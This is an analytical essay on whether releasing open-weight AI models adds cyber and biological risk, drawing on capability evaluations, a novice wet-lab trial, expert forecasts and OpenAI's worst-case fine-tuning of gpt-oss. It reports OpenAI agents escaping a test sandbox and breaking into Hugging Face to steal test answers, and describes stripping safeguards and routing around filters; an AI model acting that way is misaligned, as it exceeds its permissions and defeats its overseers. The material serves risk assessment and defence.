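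Governance did not keep pace, because the defences came years after open-weight models could make these images. Some countries did have laws against the images themselves, and the harm might have been worse without them. Eiras and colleagues want governments to punish misuse but spare developers, unless their models encourage it. Britain's planned offence fits that advice. The EU ban goes further by holding providers responsible for foreseeable misuse too, because punishing users had left the tools easy to get.

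Lawmakers took this long to act on a harm that they could see and that almost all of them condemned. They will have less evidence about a danger that nobody has yet observed, and open-weight models now follow closed ones within months. An assessor who relies on governance to make a release safe should therefore count only the defences that work on the day of release, not pending laws.

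## Judging whether cyber risk grows with capability

Much of the image abuse came from models that were modest by 2026 standards, so it is weak evidence on whether open release becomes more dangerous as models improve. Cyber attacks are a better test because breaking into a network takes skill that weaker models lack, and government testers have measured that skill in successive models. Eiras and colleagues also gave specific reasons in 2024 for thinking the risk small, and the events of 2026 are relevant to each.

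### The argument of 2024

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone misuse it, and an exploit is a working method for doing so. When the program's makers learn of a vulnerability, they normally issue a correction, called a patch, which protects users who install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability the makers don't know about yet, so no patch exists.

Eiras and colleagues hold that advanced open models add little to the risk of cyber attack. Their argument has three premises.

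1. Models generalise poorly beyond their training data. A model that has learned from known attacks is therefore bad at inventing new ones that defences would miss.
2. Nobody had shown that AI could find zero-days. A zero-day exploit can be worth more than $100,000, so people had every reason to try, but there was "no evidence to date" that it was possible.
3. Existing defences would catch the rest. Someone who relies on known exploits has to search the internet at random for systems that have missed a patch. Security systems easily detect such searches, which are also less effective than a tailored attack by an expert.

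The paper rates the skill needed to attack one ordinary target as medium, and to attack at scale as very high. It also acknowledges that progress in generative AI may change these ratings. Evidence from 2026 can therefore show whether the paper's conclusion still applies to the models that developers publish now, but not whether Eiras and his co-authors misjudged the models of 2024.

### Vulnerabilities that nobody knew about

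The second premise no longer holds for AI in general. In July 2026 closed models from OpenAI broke out of a sealed test environment and, in the process, found a zero-day in Artifactory, a widely sold program for storing software components. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, reports that the release notes for a later version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities.

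Two months earlier, on 11 May, Google's threat researchers reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working zero-day exploit. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the vulnerability was in a popular open-source tool for administering computers, and it let an intruder skip the second step of logging in. The group planned to use it against many targets, but its own errors probably hindered the plan. Google told the tool's makers, who have since issued a patch. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) reports that Google had high confidence that AI had played a part but did not identify the model, saying only that it did not think it was Google's own Gemini. The case is therefore not evidence for or against open weights.

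The first premise has held up better, but it offers less protection than it seems to. According to IANS's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit in Active Campaign* (2026), Google's findings suggest that AI speeds up the usual work of finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits rather than creating new kinds of attack. That fits the claim that models generalise poorly. But an unreported vulnerability can still be a kind of mistake that programmers have made thousands of times, so a model that has learned from many earlier examples can find it even if it generalises poorly.

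Open-weight models seem to have been weaker at this in mid-2026. Kimi K3 solved none of the tests in a set that required finding new flaws in real software. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, another report from the same testers, Irregular, found that Z.ai's model did best on short technical tasks with a clear goal and less well on long attack scenarios and open-ended searches for flaws. The second premise could therefore still support releasing those two models, but not their successors without fresh tests, since closed models had already passed that point.

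### A simulated attack on a company network

UK AISI's simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, is the most informative test of whole attacks. The network has about 20 computers in four sections, and a model starts with access to it and can use up to 100 million tokens to take full control. These are the numbers of runs in which models completed all 32 steps:

| Model | Access | Complete attacks |
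|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Closed | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Closed | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 1 of 10 |

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April. The first version of Mythos failed a second simulation, which centres on industrial equipment. The later version completed it in three of ten runs, although Anthropic had not launched a new model in between.

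If each attempt by Kimi K3 had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The true chance could be well above or below 10%, because that estimate comes from only ten runs.

UK AISI also tracks progress on shorter tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application. It measures a task's length by how long an expert would take, and estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, almost a threefold rise in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, almost a sixfold rise in a year. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and that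 nobody yet knows whether this is the start of a faster trend.

These estimates are rough. The institute timed human experts on little more than a third of its tasks, and only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test had become too easy to measure it. The institute also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which understates what models can do. But the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model from before Mythos is left out. The trend follows the most capable model at each date, and all of those were closed, so it applies to open-weight models only indirectly, through the capability lag.

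None of this directly tests the third premise, because the simulated networks have no security staff and little of the protective software that companies use. UK AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it is inside them, and can't say how it would do against good defences.

The results do undermine the reasoning behind the premise, though. Eiras and colleagues contrast crude attacks, which anyone can launch widely, with tailored ones, which require an expert. A model that can plan and carry out work that would take an expert 20 hours removes much of that difference. UK AISI estimated that one full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attempt may fail, and V4-Pro got less far than the others, but all of these prices are far below what an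 expert would charge for 20 hours.

### What attackers gain from open weights

Most of these results concern closed models, so they show that AI has become better at hacking, but not whether open release adds to the danger. That depends on how much help ordinary customers can get from closed models with the filters on.

*CyberDualEval* (November 2026) tested them in that state, scoring models on both legitimate security work and harmful requests. In one comparison, three open-weight models, including one from DeepSeek, scored highest on both, with 61.9% to 68.2% on legitimate work and 59.3% to 63.6% on harmful work. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the closed models, accepted the smallest share of the requests it should have accepted, but its greater skill made up for much of this. The most useful model for an attacker was therefore an open-weight one, even though the comparison included stronger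 closed models.

Nearly all the protection on the closed models came from outside the models. *CyberDualEval* recorded 5,614 refusals by closed models, and only 28 came from the model that received the request. In the other 5,586, the provider's filter stopped the request or the provider switched to another model. The models might have refused some of these requests themselves if the filters had not acted first, so the test doesn't show how much protection would remain without filters.

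The filters are far from perfect. With GPT-6 Astra, they acted immediately in 863 of 865 refusals, but Claude Opus 4.8 used almost 247,000 tokens on average before they cut it off. An attacker might have learned something useful by then, which reduces the gap between open and closed models.

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relies on reporting by TechCrunch. SaferAI also judged the model to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on such tasks.

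The US government's testers at CAISI got a more mixed result. In their *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests, even when the testers added a published jailbreak, but it refused none of ten exploit-development tasks. The two evaluations are compatible if SaferAI's tasks looked like ordinary technical work, because a model can refuse someone who announces a crime and still help someone who describes the same job neutrally. CAISI treats its result as the least help a criminal could expect, since it left the model's refusals in place.

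There is much less evidence from real attacks. A consultant at GuidePoint Security said that within days of GLM-5.2's release, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could adapt it for hacking. This shows interest in misusing the model, but not that anyone has used it in an attack. Neither Google's zero-day case nor the July attack on Hugging Face is confirmed to have relied on open weights. The model in Google's case remains unidentified, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on closed models.

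This lack of confirmed cases is less reassuring because investigators can't normally tell which model an attacker used. Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions but couldn't tell whether they came from a jailbroken closed model or an open-weight one until OpenAI came forward.

On this evidence, marginal risk in cyber security grows with capability. Better models can carry out more of an attack, and a provider's filters can't stop people from using an openly released model this way. Nobody has measured how much extra damage follows, so the evidence can't show that the risk already outweighs the benefits.

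A developer's own ratings may not show this growth. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a model a "Limited" cyber rating if it does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence or expand the threat beyond that from comparable open-weight models. As those comparable models become more capable, each new model could meet the second condition even while the total risk grows. The first condition would correct for this only if the assessor measured the balance from a fixed date.

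### The investigation at Hugging Face

The best argument for giving defenders open weights comes from the July attack on Hugging Face. Over a weekend, AI agents broke into part of the company's internal systems and obtained some internal datasets and several credentials, which services use to log in to one another. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruders were its own models, which had been taking a test of hacking ability. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later account, which concludes that the agents were trying to steal the test answers.

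Investigators had to review the record of the agents' actions, establish which credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face gave this work to AI models, starting with closed ones that Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The analysis required sending large amounts of the attackers' real commands to the provider, whose filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and the models "refused a large part of that work".

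Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so the attackers' data and the credentials in it never left the company's systems. The company says AI did in hours what usually takes days. It advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

Hugging Face makes its money from open models, but it is careful to state that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Closed developers could remove part of the problem by approving defenders in advance. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic both make organisations register before they can use the models best at security exploits. Registration would help only companies that had signed up before an attack, and even they would have to send stolen credentials to an outside firm during a crisis.

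The case also qualifies the earlier conclusion that most users would lose little if developers delayed their riskiest open models by some months. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, about a month before Hugging Face needed it. If Z.ai had delayed the release by some months, the investigators would have had to use an older open-weight model, and nobody has tested whether one would have been good enough.

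Investigating an attack and carrying one out are different skills, so a model may be good at the first without being equally good at the second. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. But in CAISI's test of building exploits for Chrome, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. An open-weight model that is good at analysis and poor at building exploits gives defenders much of what they need, and developers could test for that combination.

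The attack is also a rare real-world test of the premise that existing defences catch intruders. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI, flagged the intrusion, but only after the agents had taken credentials and moved through several internal systems. The company has far more technical staff than most potential victims, so the "excellent" rating that Eiras and colleagues gave to safeguards against large attacks now looks too high.

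### When equal access helps the defender

Supporters of open release often argue that defenders gain as much from a capable model as attackers do. This can be true because a patch protects everyone who installs it, whichever model an attacker uses. After JFrog, the company behind Artifactory, patched the vulnerabilities that OpenAI's models found, attackers could no longer use them against customers who had installed the patch. The operator of an online service can protect all its users by installing a patch once. If models keep finding mistakes and makers keep correcting them, well-maintained software should become steadily harder to attack.

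To defend software, however, someone has to find the vulnerability, the makers then have to write a patch, and every user has to install it, while an attacker needs only one user who hasn't. Equal access therefore favours defence where patches spread quickly, and attack where they spread slowly or where nobody maintains the software any more.

A worked timeline shows how much depends on speed. Two of its dates are real, and the rest are invented. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and let selected defenders use it first. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* lists the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software among those defenders. On 27 July, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. Suppose Kimi K3 could exploit a vulnerability that Mythos had helped to find.

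| Day | Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 April | The makers of a program get early access to the closed model |
| 30 | 7 May | They find a serious vulnerability |
| 60 | 6 June | They publish a patch |
| 74 | 20 June | A company with a good update system installs it |
| 111 | 27 July | Anyone can download an open-weight model able to exploit the vulnerability |
| 240 | 3 December | A hospital that updates its systems twice a year installs the patch |
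| Never | – | A factory keeps using a machine whose maker has gone out of business |

The company is safe with 37 days to spare. The hospital is exposed to anyone with the open-weight model for 129 days, and the factory is exposed for as long as it keeps the machine. Open release causes only part of that danger, because a patch reveals that a vulnerability existed, and skilled attackers could have used that to threaten the hospital from day 60. The open-weight model adds attackers who would have failed without it.

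In this example, the defenders are protected mostly by their head start. If the open-weight model had come out on day 0, attackers could have found the vulnerability as early as the makers did, on day 30. The company would then have been exposed for 44 days and the hospital for 210. Even when both sides get the same tool on the same day, attackers have the advantage, because they can act at once while defenders wait for the patch and then for each user to install it.

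The makers of small programs may fare worse than the timeline suggests. Those outside the group with early access can't begin their search until day 111, when attackers can begin too, so open weights bring them a benefit and a new danger at the same time. A developer could reduce the danger by giving them the model before releasing the weights. Z.ai did something similar in August with GLM-5.3, a successor that it considered unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security partners worked with the model during that time.

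Two weeks may be enough for a well-staffed software company to patch an urgent flaw. In the example, a two-week delay would shorten the hospital's exposure only from 129 days to 115, and the developer would have to wait more than four months to eliminate that exposure. No delay would protect the factory, whose owner has to replace the machine or disconnect it from the network.

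## Judging whether biological risk grows with capability

A hacker can do nearly everything at a keyboard, but someone planning a biological attack also needs physical materials, a laboratory and the skill to work in one. Eiras and colleagues therefore considered AI even less useful for biological weapons than for cyber attacks. If they are right, a model can provide a great deal of biological knowledge without adding much danger, because a lack of knowledge isn't what holds attackers back.

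### The material bottleneck

Eiras and colleagues argue that "information is not the bottleneck" and that the hardest part of an attack is buying, transporting and handling expensive or controlled materials. They rate the skill and resources needed as medium for an attack on one person and very high for an attack at scale. They conclude that open release adds little risk, because someone without those resources lacks them whether the model is open or closed.

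1. Textbooks, research papers and websites already contain most of the useful information.
2. Models don't supply practical skill, which people learn mainly by working in a laboratory.
3. Governments and suppliers control materials and equipment well enough to stop attackers.

The third premise would be enough by itself if the controls stopped everyone. Controls that stop only some people reduce the danger but don't keep it from growing. If they stop nine out of ten people who could otherwise make a weapon, and better models double the number of such people, the number who get past the controls doubles too.

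Eiras and colleagues make an exception for AI tools built for bioengineering, and ask developers to limit access to them where possible. Someone can therefore support their general claim without defending the publication of every biological model. The evidence on biological risk was weak when they wrote. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research on chatbots and biological tools and found it immature and often speculative.

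### Is the information available elsewhere?

Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, disagrees with early sceptics who argued that a chatbot could tell an attacker only what a search engine would. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he contrasts getting one assembled answer with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures something closer to expertise than recall, with 322 questions about what went wrong in difficult experiments and how to fix it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on parts of the test. Novices with language models scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices seem to have got much less out of the models than they could have, although differences between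 model versions may explain some of the gap.

The premise therefore holds for published facts but is weak for advice tailored to a particular problem. Open-weight models can give such advice too. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that in OpenAI's pre-release tests, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on biological troubleshooting.

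Eiras and colleagues also argued that biology is too complex for AI to make new discoveries easily. Specialised models have since weakened this reason for doubt. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work announced in August 2026 by Stanford University and the Arc Institute, in which AI models trained on genomes helped to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen of the designs worked.

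Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks that chatbots have so far had a relatively limited net effect on biological risk but that specialised models could change this, according to a Greek account by Enikos of a *New York Times* analysis. The exception that Eiras and colleagues made for specialised tools now looks well judged. But general and specialised models are harder to separate when a general model can operate specialised tools.

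### A laboratory trial of practical skill

Researchers can test by experiment whether a model can make up for missing laboratory experience. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

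Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together represented the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, so they had to find suitable methods and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used a model.

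The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. Success rates on the individual tasks didn't differ significantly either.

Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, the group with models finished about six days earlier, and 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the data, they also combined all five tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and even a lower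 chance of success, but the analysis gives an 85.5% probability that the models help at least a little.

So few people finished that the trial was bad at detecting moderate effects. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. If models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of producing a significant result, given the success rate observed in the internet group. Someone who initially thought a doubling and no effect equally likely should still give the doubling a chance of about 40% after learning only that the result was not significant.

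The trial is much stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a smaller one. By a standard calculation, it had more than a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 25%. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would require roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times the trial's size.

### Stronger models and better users

The models in the trial ran without the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous requests. This makes the result more relevant to open release, because anyone can run an open-weight model without filters too. Participants could use GPT-5 for about the last two weeks of the trial, and by April 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.6 had passed it on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Nobody has established that biological skill roughly follows general capability, but if it does, the trial is a fair guide to the open-weight models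 of early 2026. It is a poor guide to Kimi K3 and its successors.

How far the result applies to stronger models depends on why the participants failed. If they lacked manual skill, a better chatbot might not help them much. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, which suggests that watching someone work taught them things that written advice didn't. But if the models gave bad advice, better models would remove that obstacle.

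Hong and colleagues found that the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect answers, according to Homeland Security Newswire. They concluded that practical skill was not the only barrier. Errors that developers are trying to fix may therefore explain part of the reassuring result, and Hong and colleagues note that some newer systems designed for biology already make fewer of them.

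More skilled users could also get more help from the same models. An expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a sharper question, which many of the novices couldn't do. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Everyone received four hours of training in using models, which may have been too little.

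The trial did not test agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents may increasingly coordinate specialised biological tools at every stage from planning to laboratory automation. Users would then need to know less. This is still a prediction, and Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an agent starting a weapons project or making a dangerous organism by itself.

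Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, so their result doesn't test the premise that controls on materials hold. They treated the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell AI models, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board but had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measures in advance, which limits how much anyone could have influenced the result.

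### What developers report about the models of 2026

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had made the same judgement about Mythos 5, but said that the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

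The CB-1 finding is consistent with the trial because it concerns newer models and people with some technical training, while the trial tested older models on beginners. The finding is also a judgement about what a model could do, not a measure of what people achieved with one, as in the trial. Developers have been cautious in making such judgements. In 2025, several strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help a novice.

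The CB-2 finding is harder to interpret because Anthropic reworded the threshold in 2026. The old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new wording, a model reaches the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic calls this a clarification, not a change of substance. But the new wording appears more demanding, so an assessor shouldn't assume that "below CB-2" means the same thing before and after the change.

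Outside reviewers at MCNAIR found that the judgement on Mythos 5.1 rests mostly on tests people ran with the model, in which it did not show strategic judgement or offer expert-level ideas. As in the trial, a poor result in these tests may come from testers using the model badly.

Anthropic has a commercial stake in the dispute over open models, but reporting a dangerous capability also works against its commercial interests, because the company then limits who can use its product. It gives only vetted people and organisations direct access to Mythos 5.1. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also vet the users of their advanced capabilities. A developer that published the weights of a CB-1 model could not restrict access in this way.

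Over 30 days, Anthropic identified about 35 research efforts that raised concern, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The people in the five cases Anthropic published were working scientists, and the company couldn't tell whether they meant harm. Unlike the beginners in the trial, they may already have the laboratory skill that a model can't give them.

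In one of these cases, filters kept a researcher from using the stronger models, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones gave only limited help. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes another case, in which an intermediary service passed requests to more permissive models when Claude refused them. The operator later regained access under new identities. Closed models therefore offer imperfect protection, as Eiras and colleagues say, but this case also shows that some users look for a model that won't refuse.

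### Expert forecasts with and without safeguards

Nobody has observed an epidemic that AI helped to cause, so any estimate of its probability rests on judgement. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a 2025 survey that asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a second survey, which questioned 77 people before they learned the result of the laboratory trial and 65 of them again afterwards. The second survey also counted outbreaks that cause at least $1 trillion in damage.

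| Survey | Condition | Median forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| First survey, experts | None | 0.3% |
| First survey, experts | AI matches a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| First survey, experts | AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| First survey, experts | The same, with safeguards on models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |
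| Second survey | Before the trial result | 0.3% |
| Second survey | After the trial result | 0.2% |
| Second survey | A later trial finds 25% success with models and 5% without | 0.7% |

A 0.3% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people amounts to 300 expected deaths a year, and a 1.5% chance amounts to 1,500. Both figures are lower bounds because the question also covered larger epidemics. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which takes larger epidemics into account, estimates that if AI raised the share of science and engineering students able to make a complex pathogen by ten percentage points, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. That would mean about 10,000 expected deaths a year, although the uncertainty is high. Both studies concern AI in general, so open release would account for only part of any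 increase.

AI has already met the condition behind the 1.5% forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists on a test in April 2025, though most respondents had expected this only after 2030. But that doesn't make 1.5% the current risk, because the experts presumably took a high test score as a sign that models would help people in the laboratory, and the trial found much less help than forecasters expected. Only 5.2% of the participants with models completed the core tasks, while the median respondent in the second survey had predicted 27%. The median virologist predicted 40%, which was less accurate than the general forecasters' 16%.

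The 0.4% forecast is the most relevant to open release because the safeguards on models included a legal requirement to keep the weights of frontier models closed, along with measures against jailbreaks. The experts thought these safeguards and DNA screening would together remove about nine tenths of the added risk. Because that figure combines all the measures, it doesn't show how much closing the weights contributes or whether screening alone would achieve the same reduction.

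### Fast attack, slow defence

In cyber security, equal access to a model can sometimes favour defenders, because they can copy a patch to every computer for almost nothing. Defences against biological threats can't be copied this way: a model might help to design a vaccine in days, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to millions.

This difference underlies Dario Amodei's objection that attacks may be quick and defence slow. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, he suggests that an attacker might need only "widely available materials". He thinks that even in the best case, defence would take a multi-year effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right, publishing a model for everyone would help attackers first, and defenders' gains would come too late for many people.

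The objection depends on materials being easy to get, which Eiras and colleagues deny. Other researchers at Anthropic argue that materials have become easier to obtain because made-to-order DNA is cheaper and standard laboratory equipment is easy to buy. Their argument weakens the premise about material controls but doesn't refute it, because cheap DNA is dangerous only if suppliers sell it to the wrong people.

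Supporters of open release can therefore reply that society should guard the physical steps. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether each requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. They can refuse a suspicious order whether the customer used a closed model, an open one or no AI at all. Public-health measures, such as early detection of outbreaks and stocks of protective equipment, don't depend on which AI, if any, an attacker used either. They would also help against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents, and they can work before a vaccine exists.

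This is the best reply to Amodei's objection, but its strength depends on how many companies screen and how well. IFP, an American think tank that supports mandatory screening, aims to have more than 80% of the companies that supply synthetic DNA or machines for making it screen. That would stop fewer than 80% of attackers, because a determined one could look for a supplier that doesn't screen. IFP therefore also wants the checks kept secret enough to make such a search difficult.

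Better AI could weaken the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Many screening systems compare an order with a list of known dangers, and CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that these lists will probably fail to catch future AI designs. Checking the customer as well would help, since that doesn't depend on recognising the sequence. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* recommends requiring both checks under matching rules across countries, so that buyers can't exploit the weakest rules.

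By November 2026, the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts. Britain had also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's policy proposals include public investment in resilience to biological attacks. These efforts can reduce the risk from every kind of model, but only once they are operating.

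### Results that would change the assessment

The most useful new evidence would be a larger version of the laboratory trial, using current open-weight models with their safeguards removed. If 25% of people with a model completed the core tasks and only 5% of those without one did, supporters of open release could no longer say that models don't supply practical skill. Parry and colleagues' respondents would then more than double their forecast of the yearly risk of a major outbreak. Few respondents expect such a result soon. Their median prediction was that 7% of people using 2026 models would complete the tasks, rising to 11% in a 2030 trial.

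Opponents of open release should worry less if the larger trial found only a small effect, especially if it also included trained biologists and AI agents. Amodei says rigorous testing before release should settle whether attackers or defenders gain more, so he ought to accept such a result. Another year without an attack should change few minds, because such attacks are rare anyway.

Supporters and opponents could also learn from independent checks on DNA suppliers. If suppliers reliably stopped suspicious orders, including orders for unfamiliar sequences, the premise that controls on materials work would be much stronger. If many suspicious orders got through, that premise would fail even for models that give only modest help.

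The timing of these tests matters as much as their size. Hong and colleagues began their trial in June 2025 and published the results in February 2026, two months before the release of Kimi K2.6. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four to seven months on most measures, so a similar trial would have to start soon after a closed model reached a new level of biological skill. Otherwise, developers might publish the weights of an equally capable model before anyone knew the result.

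## Testing a model before release and choosing how to release it

The laboratory trial of biological skill took eight months from first session to published result, and few developers will hold back a finished model for that long. They need quicker tests of what a hostile user could turn the model into and which safeguards would withstand the attempt. They can then choose how widely to release it. An outside reviewer can follow the same steps to check the decision.

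### Deciding which attacker to test for

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* divides a model's users into four groups by skill and resources: ordinary users who rely on tools that others have published, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and organisations with resources like the developer's own. Once a professional team has stripped a model's safeguards and shared the result, an ordinary user only has to download it. Testers should therefore imitate the most capable group likely to try removing the safeguards, even if that group is small.

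*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* recommends writing down a profile of the assumed attacker before testing begins, much as medical researchers register the plan of a trial. The profile covers technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. It lets readers compare different developers' results and makes it harder for a developer to see the results first and then choose an attacker who would have failed.

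Developers of open-weight models have often reported only how frequently the finished model refuses unsafe requests, but a serious attacker would start by removing the safeguard that makes it refuse.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a more demanding test. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cyber security. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training tools and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who was unable to build a comparable model from scratch.

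The researchers first made a version that complied with almost every unsafe request and kept its other abilities. They then trained separate versions to excel in each field. The biology version trained on specialist questions and learned to use a web browser better. The cyber version trained on 264 puzzles that involve breaking into a practice system to find hidden text. OpenAI kept all these versions private.

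The researchers compared the hostile version of gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. In biology, they tested o3 without its refusals to approximate what an attacker could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological threat. A hostile version of gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would presumably be below that level too.

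| | Biology | Cyber security |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the hostile training | Large gains on many tests | Slight gains, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the others | No better on any test |
| Compared with open-weight models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not tested |
| Compared with human experts | Better at long written answers about biological threats, worse at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions | No expert score available |

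SecureBio ran four further biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the hostile versions matched o3 and scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

The rival open-weight models had no hostile training, so the study probably underestimates what they can do and exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. It may also underestimate gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had little training data and used simple tools, and that an attacker might make the model more capable by training it on the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out.

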